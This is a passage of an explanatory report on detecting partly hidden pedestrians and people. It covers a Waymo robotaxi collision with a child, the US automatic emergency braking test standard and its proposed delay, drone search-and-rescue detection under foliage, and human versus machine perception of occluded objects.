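The strongest criticism of Waymo's comparison is that good drivers avoid needing such quick reactions. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, divides the usual legal phrase "careful and competent" into noticing a risk in time (careful) and having the skill to deal with it (competent). NIEON mostly represents competence. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues make a similar criticism of the whole field in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024). They say the field tests automated cars mainly on avoiding collisions and has no thorough way of judging how well they drive the rest of the time.

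A careful driver would have had plenty to notice. It was drop-off time, NHTSA lists other children and a crossing guard nearby, and the car had just stopped outside the school. A parent who knew the street would probably have expected a car door to open somewhere in the queue.

The criticism is less convincing on the speed limit. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Newton infers that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. It may have been, but it had just come out of a turn and could still have been gaining speed. In the example above, it was about 7 metres past the end of the slower zone when the girl emerged. If it had been accelerating at 1 metre per second squared or more, which is gentle, it would have left that zone at under 15 mph. In any case, the SUV would have hidden the child just as well wherever the slower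 zone ended.

Waymo's defenders answer that the realistic alternative is an ordinary driver, and that many drivers would have been going faster than 17 mph or looking elsewhere. In Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, Leonora Camner of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets similarly argues that speeding and distracted people are the more persistent danger to children, and that more Waymo cars, with better street design, would make the streets safer.

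That is a reasonable argument for allowing the cars on the road, and it may well be true. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a car can be safer than the average driver and still pass a school queue too fast. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that this is the second time in federal records that a Waymo car made contact with a child. Two cases are still too few to compare the cars with human drivers.

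A better reply is that caution causes delay. According to the survey of driver models, a driver who is too careful makes an automated car impractical. Driving a kilometre at 10 mph instead of 17 takes an extra minute and a half, and in many cities parked cars line nearly every street. But passing one 30-metre queue at 10 mph adds only about 3 seconds, so although delay is a good reason not to drive that slowly everywhere, it is a poor reason not to slow down beside a queue outside a school.

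### Planning for people nobody can see

A tracker can't follow someone the sensors have never detected, so the planning software has to assume that someone could come out of a hidden area. One way to do this is to place an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of every hidden area, give them a plausible running speed, and check whether the car could avoid hitting them if they came out at the worst moment.

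Suppose the imaginary child runs at speed $u$ and has to cross a gap $c$ between the parked vehicle and the car's path. She reaches the path after $c/u$ seconds. If the car is closer than $vc/u$ when she appears, its front has already gone by when she gets there. If it is further away than its stopping distance, $vt+v^2/2a$, it can stop. The front of the car can hit her only if she appears while the car is between these two distances. To close that range completely, the planner has to keep the speed at or below

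$$v=2a\left(\frac{c}{u}-t\right)$$

With the earlier values (braking at 8 metres per second squared, a child moving at 3 metres a second and a delay of 0.3 seconds), a gap of 1 metre allows a speed of about 1 mph, 1.5 metres allows 7 mph, and 2 metres allows 13 mph. Even at these speeds, a child could still run into the side of the car.

Hardly anyone would accept a taxi that passed every parked van at 1 mph, but a smaller reduction in speed still helps a lot. With a gap of 1 metre, slowing from 17 mph to 10 mph shortens the dangerous range from 3.4 metres to 1.1 metres. Widening the gap to 2 metres while staying at 17 mph shortens it slightly more, to 0.8 metres. On a narrow street, there may be no room to move over, or doing so may bring the car closer to people on the other pavement.

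A simpler rule sets the speed by sight distance alone, so that the car can always stop within the part of its lane that it can see is clear. This works well for a bend or the brow of a hill. It would not have helped much on 24th Street, where the lane ahead was presumably in full view and the danger came from the side. To account for that danger, the clear distance would have to end at the next gap from which somebody could step out, so the speed would again depend on an imaginary pedestrian.

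Because the worst case is so restrictive, a practical planner needs to estimate how likely it is that someone is there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a child running out as the car passes is 1 in 10 million for an ordinary row of parked cars at night and 1 in 10,000 for a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. If the collisions would be equally severe, slowing down prevents a thousand times as much expected harm in the second case, for the same few seconds of delay. The planner can get much of the information it needs to distinguish the two cases from a map and the time of day.

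This approach is weak because its probabilities come from rare events. A fleet may pass thousands of school queues before a child runs out of one, so if the estimated risk were ten times too low, the cars would drive too fast for months without any visible trouble. A planner can guard against this by assuming a higher risk wherever it has little data.

Waymo's statement doesn't say whether the software had allowed for hidden children before the girl appeared. A speed of 17 mph in a 25 mph zone could mean that the software was keeping the car slow because of the queue, or only that the car hadn't finished speeding up after the turn. The material NHTSA requested could help distinguish the two, because it includes the car's speed and acceleration before the crash and an explanation of the software's decisions. If the software planned to continue at 17 mph past the Suburban, it had probably made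 some allowance for the queue, though too little, but if it planned to accelerate towards 25 mph, it had probably made none.

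## Braking tests with standing and hidden pedestrians

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when it detects a person in the car's path. It assists a human driver and acts only when a collision is imminent. Engineers test it by driving a car at a dummy on a test track. The car avoids the dummy only if the sensors, software and brakes all work, so a collision does not necessarily mean that the camera or the person detector failed.

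The US rules are in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA published in May 2024 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. They apply to new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) fully loaded. Most manufacturers currently have until September 2029 to comply, though NHTSA has proposed a delay.

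### The scenarios and the pass mark

The standard has four pedestrian scenarios, one of which, the open crossing, can start from either side.

| Scenario | Dummy | Dummy's speed | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | Adult | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Crossing from the left | Adult | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Crossing from behind parked vehicles | Child | 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
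| Standing in the path | Adult | 0 | 10–55 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Walking along the path | Adult | 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Daylight and darkness |

Darkness here means at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. The car has to pass with its low beams and again with its high beams. The standing dummy has its back to the car, and its legs don't move. The dummy walking along the path moves away from the car.

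The adult dummy is the size of an average man, with a black top, blue legs and no facial features. The child dummy is the size of a six- or seven-year-old. A dummy's legs swing in step when it moves, and it reflects radar about as well as a person of the same size.

The standard also sets the overlap, which is how far across the front of the car the dummy would be at impact. At 50% it would be in the middle, and at 25% it would be a quarter of the way in from one side. The tests with a dummy standing or walking along the road use 25%, and the daylight test with a dummy crossing from the right uses both.

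The car holds a steady speed from four seconds before the expected impact, which at 55 km/h is 61 metres away, and nobody touches the brake pedal. To pass, the car must warn the driver and brake without touching the dummy, so even a bump at 2 km/h is a failure. NHTSA can pick any speed in the range because some cars in earlier tests avoided an obstacle at one speed but hit it at a lower one. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the agency buys cars on the open market, without telling the manufacturer, to check them.

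### The hidden child and the error in the test

In the obstructed scenario, two dummy vehicles stand in a row, 1 metre to the right of the tested car's side. The child walks out 1 metre beyond the front of the farther vehicle. If the tested car is 1.9 metres wide and has a camera on its centre line, 2 metres behind the bumper, the middle of the child comes into view about 2 metres to the side of the centre line and reaches that line about 1.5 seconds later.

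A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared has 0.79 seconds at 40 km/h, or 0.60 seconds at 50 km/h, to detect a hidden child and start braking, according to the formula in the previous section. On the open crossing, the dummy is always in view and starts walking at least 2.9 seconds before the expected impact when the overlap is 50%.

NHTSA (2024) amended this scenario in November 2024 because it was stricter than intended for very narrow cars at the limits of the permitted tolerances. The reason seems to be that the parked vehicles stand a fixed distance from the side of the tested car, so they are closer to the centre line of a narrower car and the child appears later. At 50 km/h, a car 1.6 metres wide would have 0.49 seconds after the child appears. The May 2024 text also allowed the parked vehicles to be 10 centimetres closer than specified and the child to be 15 centimetres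 short of the car's centre line at impact, which together would leave only 0.32 seconds.

### Results for six cars

In 2023, NHTSA ran the pedestrian tests with six cars from model years 2023 and 2024. The table gives the highest speed, in km/h, at which each car avoided the dummy. Where there are three figures, they are for daylight, low beams and high beams. The crossing results are for a dummy coming from the right with 50% overlap.

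| Car | Crossing (limit 60) | From behind vehicles (limit 50) | Standing (limit 55) | Walking along (limit 65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Corolla Hybrid | 60 / 60 / 60 | 50 | 55 / 55 / 55 | 65 / 65 / 65 |
| Mazda CX-90 | 60 / 60 / 60 | 40 | 55 / 55 / 55 | 65 / 60 / 65 |
| BMW iX | 60 / 60 / 60 | 50 | 55 / 55 / 55 | 65 / 40 / 65 |
| Ford F-150 Lightning | 60 / 50 / 60 | 50 | 55 / 30 / 55 | 65 / 40 / 65 |
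| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | 60 / 50 / 50 | 40 | 55 / 50 / 55 | 60 / 60 / 60 |
| Nissan Pathfinder | 60 / 60 / 60 | 40 | 55 / 20 / 55 | 50 / none / none |

These figures slightly overstate the cars' performance, because some cars hit the dummy at 10 km/h but avoided it at much higher speeds. Only the Corolla avoided the dummy in every scenario at every speed tested.

In daylight, standing still did not make the dummy harder to avoid. All six cars stopped for it from 55 km/h. When the dummy walked in from the right to the same 25% overlap, the Ioniq 5 stopped only from speeds up to 40 km/h, and the Pathfinder and the iX only up to 50 km/h. A standing dummy is in the car's path for the whole approach, so the software doesn't have to predict where it will go. A walking dummy at 25% overlap enters the path of a 1.9-metre-wide car only about a third of a second before the expected impact.

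With low beams, the standing dummy was much harder for two of the cars. The Pathfinder's best speed fell from 55 to 20 km/h and the F-150's from 55 to 30. Both reached 55 km/h again with high beams. The walking-along test was even harder with low beams, and only the Corolla reached its limit.

The cars also did worse when the pedestrian came out from behind parked vehicles. All six avoided the adult on the open crossing at 60 km/h in daylight, but three of them avoided the hidden child only up to 40 km/h. The child dummy was also smaller than the adult one, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding. If the three cars braked at the rate assumed above, they may have detected the child at 50 km/h but hit it because they took 0.6 to 0.8 seconds to start braking hard.

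### When a collision isn't the camera's fault

The headlamp comparison gives the clearest evidence about the camera, because radar doesn't depend on visible light and the brakes were the same in both tests. If a car hits the standing dummy at 40 km/h with low beams but avoids it with high beams, the camera probably had too little light with low beams to find the dummy in time. The same tests included a stationary dummy car, and four of the six cars did almost as well against it in the dark as by day, so their braking still worked at night. A dummy car is an easier target, though, since it has reflectors and a large radar echo.

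The overlap results suggest a problem in other parts of the system. The Ioniq 5 avoided the crossing dummy at 60 km/h when the expected impact was in the middle of the car, but only up to 40 km/h when it was a quarter of the way across the car's width. The dummy, its walking speed and the daylight were the same in both cases. The software was more likely too slow to predict that the dummy would enter the car's path.

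Radar can't use speed to distinguish a standing person from a signpost or manhole cover, because they all approach a moving car at the same speed. The software may therefore not brake for a radar echo until the camera confirms that it comes from a person. If the software that combines the two sensors' data, a process called fusion, fails to match the camera's detection with the radar echo, the car may not brake even though both sensors registered the person.

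The BMW iX hit the stationary dummy car in 4 of 15 daylight runs at 10 to 50 km/h, barely slowing before each impact. When its regenerative braking, which slows the car through the electric motor, was at the highest setting, the iX avoided the dummy car in all 30 runs at speeds up to 80 km/h. The sensors were the same, so either the setting affected how the software responded or something else differed between the sessions. NHTSA found no effect this large in the other electric cars it tested.

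The speed at impact can also help show whether a car detected the obstacle. A car that hits an obstacle at 39 km/h from a starting speed of 40 has hardly braked, so it may never have detected it. The Ioniq 5 approached the dummy car at 60 km/h and hit it at between 1 and 3 km/h. The standard counts both results as failures, although the Ioniq 5 had clearly detected the dummy car and braked slightly too late or not quite hard enough.

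A car can also fail to brake at high speed by design. NHTSA concluded from carmakers' comments that they limit false braking mainly by making their systems less responsive at higher speeds. Distinguishing this from a failure to detect the pedestrian again requires the software's intermediate outputs.

### Is a no-contact rule practicable?

Carmakers supported automatic braking in principle but objected to requiring no contact at these speeds. They argued that a system sensitive enough to pass would brake more often for no reason, and would sometimes have to brake before the driver could steer round the obstacle. They also said that many cars would need new hardware. NHTSA partly accepted the point about hardware and added the cost of a radar sensor for 5% of new cars to its estimate.

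After the rule came out, carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused both. The standard has 12 combinations of scenario, overlap and light. If a car avoids the dummy 95% of the time and each run is independent, it has a 54% chance of getting through one run of each combination without contact. If it needs only five successes out of seven in each, the chance is about 96%. But under the looser rule, a car that hits the dummy in one run out of five would also have an 85% chance of passing any one test.

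The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, pointed to research with three cars in which the timing of automatic braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.1 metres in that time, so a manufacturer that wants to be confident of never touching the dummy has to aim to stop well short of it. The obstructed scenario leaves little room for that margin.

NHTSA answered that the law allows standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology, and that one car had already met the requirements without being designed for them. That car also cost less than the average new car. Its result is good evidence that a car can pass the pedestrian tests, but weaker evidence that every manufacturer could pass them on every run, because one success shows little about how often a car would fail over hundreds of runs.

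Consumer test results give some support to the agency's optimism. In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, the share of cars that avoided a stationary car from 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% to 56% between model years 2023 and 2024. NHTSA also notes that Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer programme, tests at similar speeds and gives many cars full marks. But the IIHS figures are for a stopped car, which is larger and easier to detect than a pedestrian, and a car with full marks from Euro NCAP could still fail the US tests.

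The argument about false braking is harder to judge. The standard has two tests for it, both at 80 km/h, but neither includes a pedestrian. In one the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it drives between two parked vehicles. A manufacturer could therefore lower the confidence threshold for people until the car passed the pedestrian braking tests, and the car could still pass the false-braking tests even if it braked for someone waiting on the kerb. Drivers would soon complain about such a car, but a track test with people on the pavement would be a better check.

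### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026, the agency issued a notice of proposed rulemaking that would move the deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the extension is only a proposal. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) describes it correctly. The public has 60 days from the notice's publication to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless a final rule changes it.

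NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". According to the agency, preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars show that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no pass rates and doesn't separate pedestrian tests from tests with a car ahead. Without figures, readers can't tell whether performance has improved since the 2023 tests, which had already found trouble with low beams.

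The notice also gives a commercial reason, which Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* quotes. The agency fears that manufacturers might be unable to certify some cars and so couldn't legally sell them. This could happen because a car that fails even one scenario does not comply, however well it does in the others.

Carmakers have wanted changes since 2024. John Bozzella, president of the Alliance, called the agency's refusal to relax the standard "a disastrous decision," according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. He said it would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The group challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month.

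Safety groups object to the delay. In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety treats the proposal as if it were already a decision. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group's view that the delay is unnecessary and endangers road users. The group also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking too. This is a fair criticism of the inconsistency, but it doesn't show that ordinary cars can pass the tests by 2029, since robotaxis carry far more expensive sensors.

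When NHTSA issued the standard, it estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year, counting both pedestrian crashes and collisions with a car ahead. At that rate, a two-year delay could lead to roughly 700 more deaths if no manufacturer met the standard early. The actual number would probably be lower, because the agency expected many models to comply before the deadline.

A staged deadline would be a reasonable compromise. The original 2023 proposal gave manufacturers an extra year for some of the pedestrian tests in darkness, but the agency dropped this when it gave them five years for every test. If the remaining problems are at high speed and in low light, there is little reason to delay the daylight test with a standing pedestrian. All six cars could already pass that test at its top speed in 2023, though they would still have to pass it reliably at every lower speed.

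### People the tests leave out

Every dummy in the standard is upright, so a car can pass without being tested on someone who is lying down, kneeling or crouching. Detectors trained on upright people can do very badly on these postures. None of the dummies is in a wheelchair, pushing a bicycle or using a walking frame. Advocacy groups raised the absence of wheelchair users and cyclists before the standard was final. NHTSA says its performance requirements will focus on pedestrians until it has done the research to support a wider proposal.

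A bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (2026), would give the agency 180 days after enactment to start amending the standard to cover vulnerable road users. It would also set the compliance deadline no later than September 2029, which would rule out the proposed delay.

The tests also provide little evidence about how well cars detect people who stay partly hidden. The child behind the parked vehicles goes from completely hidden to fully visible in a fraction of a second, so the scenario mainly measures how fast the car reacts. The standing dummy is always in the open. No test has someone standing still with only their head and shoulders showing above a parked car, the kind of pedestrian that detectors miss most often on the street benchmarks. The tests also don't include a hidden pedestrian in the dark.

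The child dummy only walks. If it ran at 3 metres a second, the speed assumed earlier for the girl in Santa Monica, it would come into view about 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car needs 12 metres to stop even if it brakes immediately, so it could not pass the test with any detector. Under the standard, the driver is responsible for slowing down beforehand in such cases.

The tests also don't reach the speeds allowed on fast roads. In 2019, nearly half of the pedestrians killed by the front of a car or light truck in the United States were on roads with a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h) or more. The braking function has to operate at up to 73 km/h, but the test with a standing pedestrian stops at 55 km/h and no pedestrian test goes above 65 km/h.

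Because the tests are published and always use the same dummy, manufacturers can also tune their systems to detect it. A carmaker can buy the dummy, film it thousands of times and add the images to its training data. The detector could then become very good at finding a dummy with no face, a black top and blue trousers, without getting much better at finding real people. There is no evidence here that any carmaker has done this. The agency can choose the test speed, which makes it harder to tune the timing of the brakes, but the dummy still looks the same. A simple check would be to repeat the tests with clothes, body shapes and postures that manufacturers don't know in advance.

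Crash records are also useful evidence, because real pedestrians don't match the test dummy. NHTSA cites a 2022 IIHS estimate that cars with pedestrian braking have 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. That reduction is worthwhile, but much smaller than the daylight track results might lead a buyer to expect. The difference isn't necessarily because systems are tuned to the dummy, since the estimate covers older systems and real crashes also happen at night, in the rain and at speeds the track tests never reach.

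## Searching from the air for people lying under trees

An injured hiker on the forest floor is lying down, motionless, mostly hidden by leaves, and tiny when seen from the air. The earlier cases mostly involved one of these difficulties at a time. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) describe photographs from a police search in which each pixel covered about 4 centimetres of ground. At that scale, a person lying flat fits in a box of roughly 43 by 12 pixels. If leaves cover 80% of him, only about 100 of those pixels show him, scattered in small patches.

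A person lying still under trees is harder to find mainly because they won't walk into a gap where a camera could see them. Sambolek, who helped create one of the main test datasets, says stationary people are the most common case in search and rescue.

### Search exercises and actors

*Deep Learning Approach in Aerial Imagery for Supporting Land Search and Rescue* (Božić-Štulić, Marušić and Gotovac, 2019) introduced HERIDAL, one of the two main datasets in this field. It contains drone photographs of Mediterranean landscapes in which people are small and often blend into the background. The photographs come from practice mountain searches and measure 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, a 2025 survey, lists the flying height as 40 to 65 metres.

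SARD, the other dataset, contains 1,981 frames of drone video shot from lower altitudes, in which actors play injured or lost people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) point out in *AegisBench* that both datasets show calm, clear, well-lit conditions, although many searches start at night or after a storm.

Neither dataset is a good test of occlusion. In *Real-Time Person Detection in Wooded Areas Using Thermal Images*, Ramírez-Ayala, González-Hernández and colleagues (2023) say they made their own thermal dataset because the available colour datasets don't take occlusion into account. Without a visibility ratio for each person, researchers can't calculate separate miss rates for people in a meadow and people under a bush.

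Copied images can also inflate a detector's test score. Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test photographs in one repackaged release of HERIDAL were identical to training photographs, which a detector could memorise. They removed the duplicates and tested only on locations absent from the training data, which left 3,091 people at 15 locations.

### Recall at places the detector hasn't seen

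Venkat and Anjali work for the drone software company that paid for the study. They trained YOLO11n, a small standard detector, and set its confidence threshold at one location to allow 0.5 false alarms per photograph. At the new locations, it found 45.1% of the people and produced 0.87 false alarms per photograph, so the threshold did not transfer well. The detector worked on photographs shrunk to a fifth of their original width, so a person 50 pixels long became 10 pixels long. A larger detector working at full resolution might find more people, but it would need much more computing power than a small drone carries.

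A second network, run on the ground, rechecked the detector's 16 best candidates in each photograph and raised recall to 53.7%. The false alarm rate fell to 0.64 overall but rose at some locations, so that improvement is uncertain.

The same team filmed a person who kept still while lying in the open, sitting by a tree or positioned half under the canopy. When the person wore earth colours, YOLO11n ranked them among its 16 best candidates in at most 7.5% of the samples from heights of 60 to 117 metres. A bright vest raised this to as much as 100% at 90 metres and 95% at 60 metres, but to no more than 33% at 117 metres. In another clip, the detector ranked someone walking in red on pale gravel among its best candidates in up to 92% of frames from 117 metres.

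The detector judged each frame separately, so clothing and background are more likely than walking to explain the difference. The samples are few and come from one site, and height, pose and tree cover changed together.

Darkness can make people even harder to detect than leaves do. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, then high-school students, artificially darkened the HERIDAL and SARD photographs by about 4.5 stops, which leaves less than a twentieth of the light. Three detectors then found nobody. In 300 real night photographs, only 2 of 759 people were detected.

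### A real search

Venkat and Anjali also report that Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, who was missing in the wilderness. The detector had reached 84.0% recall and 78.6% precision on the HERIDAL dataset, but in the search footage it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team and marked bushes, rocks and branches as people.

The missing woman may not have been in any of the frames, so the lack of a lead doesn't prove that the detector missed her. The searchers it overlooked are better evidence that it misses people, because they were in view. False alarms also matter at this scale, because at the HERIDAL test's rate of 0.87 per frame, someone would have to check more than 16,000 of them across 18,759 frames.

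Results were similar on the police photographs mentioned earlier. Anomaly detectors, which mark whatever differs from its surroundings, had a precision below 3.5%, so more than 96.5% of their marks were wrong.

### How airborne optical sectioning works

A detector can't recover parts of the body that a photograph doesn't show, but a shoulder hidden by leaves from one position may be visible from another a few metres away. Oliver Bimber's group at Johannes Kepler University in Linz, Austria, therefore uses airborne optical sectioning (AOS), which combines many pictures taken from different positions into one.

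If a point on the ground is visible in 20% of views, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten views is

$$1-(1-0.2)^{10}=1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

This assumes the views are independent. Two pictures taken 10 centimetres apart show the ground through nearly the same gaps, so the second adds almost nothing. If the ten views came in five such pairs, the chance would fall to 67%. The drone therefore has to spread its pictures over a wide area.

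Looking straight down also helps. *Combined person classification with airborne optical sectioning* (Kurmi, Schedl and Bimber, 2022) shows that a slanting line of sight passes through more foliage. By its formula, a point visible in 20% of vertical views is visible in about 10% of views at 45 degrees from the vertical and 4% at 60 degrees.

The software doesn't know which views are clear, so it averages them all. It projects each picture onto a model of the ground, using the drone's position and direction at that moment, and then averages the values that land on the same spot. A person on the ground lands in the same place every time. A branch above the ground lands somewhere different in each picture, and its image spreads over a width of

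$$b=\frac{o\,a}{h-o}$$

where $o$ is the branch's height, $a$ the width of the area over which the drone took pictures, and $h$ the drone's height. With $a$ at 30 metres and $h$ at 35, a twig 2 metres up spreads over 1.8 metres and a branch 15 metres up over 22.5 metres. A fern frond 10 centimetres above the person's chest spreads over only 9 centimetres, so the method does little about plants that lie almost on top of someone.

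Averaging makes both the person and the leaves fainter. Suppose a body appears 10 units warmer than the ground in a thermal picture, and the leaves vary randomly around the ground's temperature with a standard deviation of 5 units. If the body is visible in 6 of 30 pictures, its average is only 2 units above the ground's. But the random variation from the leaves falls to about 0.8 units, so the body's outline can become visible when the software increases the contrast.

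### Field tests against single images

*Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, 2020) reports the main test. Volunteers lay in random poses under broadleaf, conifer and mixed forest near Linz, keeping still or moving only slightly. A drone with a thermal camera flew over them at 30 to 35 metres, usually taking about 360 pictures over a square of 30 by 30 metres. Schedl and colleagues trained one YOLO detector on combined images and another on single images, then tested both on ten flights.

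| Measure | Single images | Combined images |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 24.8% | 92.2% |
| Recall | 50.4% | 93.0% |
| Precision | 25.1% | 96.4% |

On the combined images, the detector found 53 of 57 people and raised two false alarms, one for some branches and one for a dog. It found 9 of 12 people in mixed forest and 44 of 45 elsewhere. Without contrast strengthening, it found only 44 of the 57.

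The comparison is somewhat biased in the method's favor. The labels for the single images came from the combined ones, so a person completely hidden by leaves in one image would still count as a miss there. A searcher would also have all 360 images to go through. And the 57 appearances came from only two flights, with ten people each, over the same patch of forest on the same day. Even so, the gap in precision is very large, and the advantage is probably real.

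All the people in the training images were lying in an open meadow. This works because, after contrast adjustment, a combined image of someone under trees looks much like one of someone in the open, so nobody has to collect examples of every possible pattern of leaves. For single images, adding artificial obstacles to the training data lowered average precision from 24.8% to 18.4%. A detector trained on thermal street scenes, where people are mostly upright, scored below 0.1% on the single forest images. Schedl and colleagues attribute this more to the warm city backgrounds than to the postures.

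In a second study, *An autonomous drone for search and rescue in forests* (2021), Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber moved the processing onto the drone. The drone found 38 of 42 hidden people in 17 experiments. It found 30 of 34 on fixed flight paths, and all eight in the remaining experiments, where it could return to check a doubtful detection.

### Why combine the images before detection

Running the detector on each picture separately and pooling the results would be simpler, but no single picture may show enough of the person. For example, a detector might need at least five of ten body patches to be visible at once, with each patch visible in 20% of views. It would then have about a 3% chance of success in any one view and a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in ten views. If the software first combines the ten views, each patch has an 89% chance of appearing in at least one of them, and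 the chance that at least five patches appear is over 99%.

Real leaves hide neighbouring patches together, and averaging weakens patches that appear only once, so the true advantage is smaller. But pooling detections has another drawback, because it pools the false alarms too. Over one conifer forest with nobody in it, the best single-image detector raised an average of 18 false alarms per picture, while the best detector for combined images raised none.

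Pooling can still help after detection. Kurmi and colleagues made a series of overlapping combined images, ran the detector on each, and merged the scores for each spot on the ground. Before merging, in broadleaf forest at a flying speed of 10 metres a second, the lowest score for a real person was 0.008 and the highest for a false detection was 0.224, so no threshold could separate them. After merging, the lowest score for a real person was 0.016 and the highest for a false detection was 0.004, so a threshold between the two could. The researchers made only one flight for each speed and type of forest, which is too few to show how reliable such a threshold would be.

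### Flight time, alignment and people who move

The 2020 flights took about 10 minutes for each small square, and calculating the camera positions for 300 pictures took another 24 minutes. Later versions fly in a straight line and rely on the drone's own sensors. Kurmi and colleagues combined 30 pictures at a time, along a strip about 27.6 metres wide. The first two columns of the table use their figures. The other columns are calculations that assume a walking speed of 3 km/h and ignore turns and battery changes.

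| Flying speed | Time to collect one combined image | Combined images of each spot | Distance a walker covers meanwhile | Time to search 1 km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 27.6 s | 55 | 23 m | 10 hours |
| 4 m/s | 6.9 s | 14 | 5.8 m | 2.5 hours |
| 10 m/s | 2.8 s | 5.5 | 2.3 m | 1 hour |

Flying faster leaves fewer chances to detect each person. It also reduces the blur of moving people, but even at the highest flying speed a walker is blurred across more than two metres. Someone lying still is the easiest target for this method but the hardest for background subtraction.

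Several drones can take pictures at once. Amala Arokia Nathan, Strand and colleagues (2025), in *An autonomous drone swarm for detecting and tracking anomalies among dense vegetation*, used six, which moved closer together when they found something. Aligning their pictures is harder because each drone's compass drifts differently. An error of 5 degrees shifts a point 15 metres from the centre of the picture by 1.3 metres, enough to miss a person's body. Searching for the right correction for every drone would take too long, so the software adds several slightly rotated copies of each picture. The correctly rotated copies reinforce one another and the others spread out, but the resulting mark on the ground is larger and less exact.

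After operators sent it to the right areas, the swarm located one person lying down and one standing in dense forest, both of whom the group's earlier method had missed. When it followed two people walking together under the trees, its recall was 92.3%, which is the share of moments during that one walk, not the share of people found. The software looks for whatever is most unusual, in this case in temperature, so ground warmed by the sun can draw the swarm away.

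Thermal AOS works only if a person is warmer than their surroundings, and sunlit branches can look as warm as skin. Amala Arokia Nathan and colleagues searched for the lying and standing people just before sunrise, which made the test easier than it would have been on a summer afternoon.

### Human searchers and the same photographs

By 2020, Croatian mountain rescuers had used drones for more than seven years. Searchers normally look through the photographs by eye after the flight, which is slow and tiring. *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* (Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues, 2020) compared experts with a detector on the same photographs. The detector had higher recall than the experts, while the experts were more accurate when they worked on pictures the detector had already marked. The photographs came from simulated missions and the group tested its own detector,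 so the results of a real search could differ. Searchers' fatigue is also one reason *Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024) applies methods for studying human vision to detecting partly hidden people from the air.

A searcher who sees only the places the software selects can't find anyone it left out. In Venkat and Anjali's HERIDAL test, YOLO11n's full set of detections included 81% of the people, but the 16 best per photograph included only 71%, which is the most that someone reviewing those 16 could have found.

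As with a lost track, what an empty search result means depends on how likely the drone was to find someone who was there. If the hiker had a 40% chance of being in a certain valley, and the flight would have found him there half the time, an empty result lowers that chance to 25%. If the flight would have found him only 5% of the time, which is plausible for someone in earth colours under trees, the chance is still 39%, and the ground team should give the valley almost the same priority as before the flight.

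## How people and machines compare in experiments

Laboratory experiments show people and machines the same partly hidden objects to test whether people recognize them better, which a detector's miss rate alone can't show. In a 2019 experiment, people named such objects far more accurately than neural networks did. By 2024, the best network came within three percentage points of people's accuracy when over half of the object was hidden. Machines have done much worse on questions about the hidden part itself and on figures made only of moving dots.

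### How people see a partly hidden object

Amodal completion is perceiving a partly hidden object as whole. *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* gives the example of a black rectangle covering part of a grey oval. People see an oval that continues behind the rectangle, not a grey shape with a piece missing. One clue is the T-junction, where the oval's outline stops at the rectangle's edge.

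People find it hard not to fill in the hidden part of a shape. A circle with a notch cut out of it stands out among whole circles. But if another shape fits against the notch, people see a whole circle partly covered by that shape, and they take longer to find the notched one.

Knowledge doesn't always change what people see. According to *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, people may complete a shape in a way that contradicts what they know about the object, even if they remember seeing it uncovered. But *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* reports that learning the names of objects influenced how people recognised ambiguous shapes. So completing an outline and working out what is behind an obstacle seem to be partly separate abilities.

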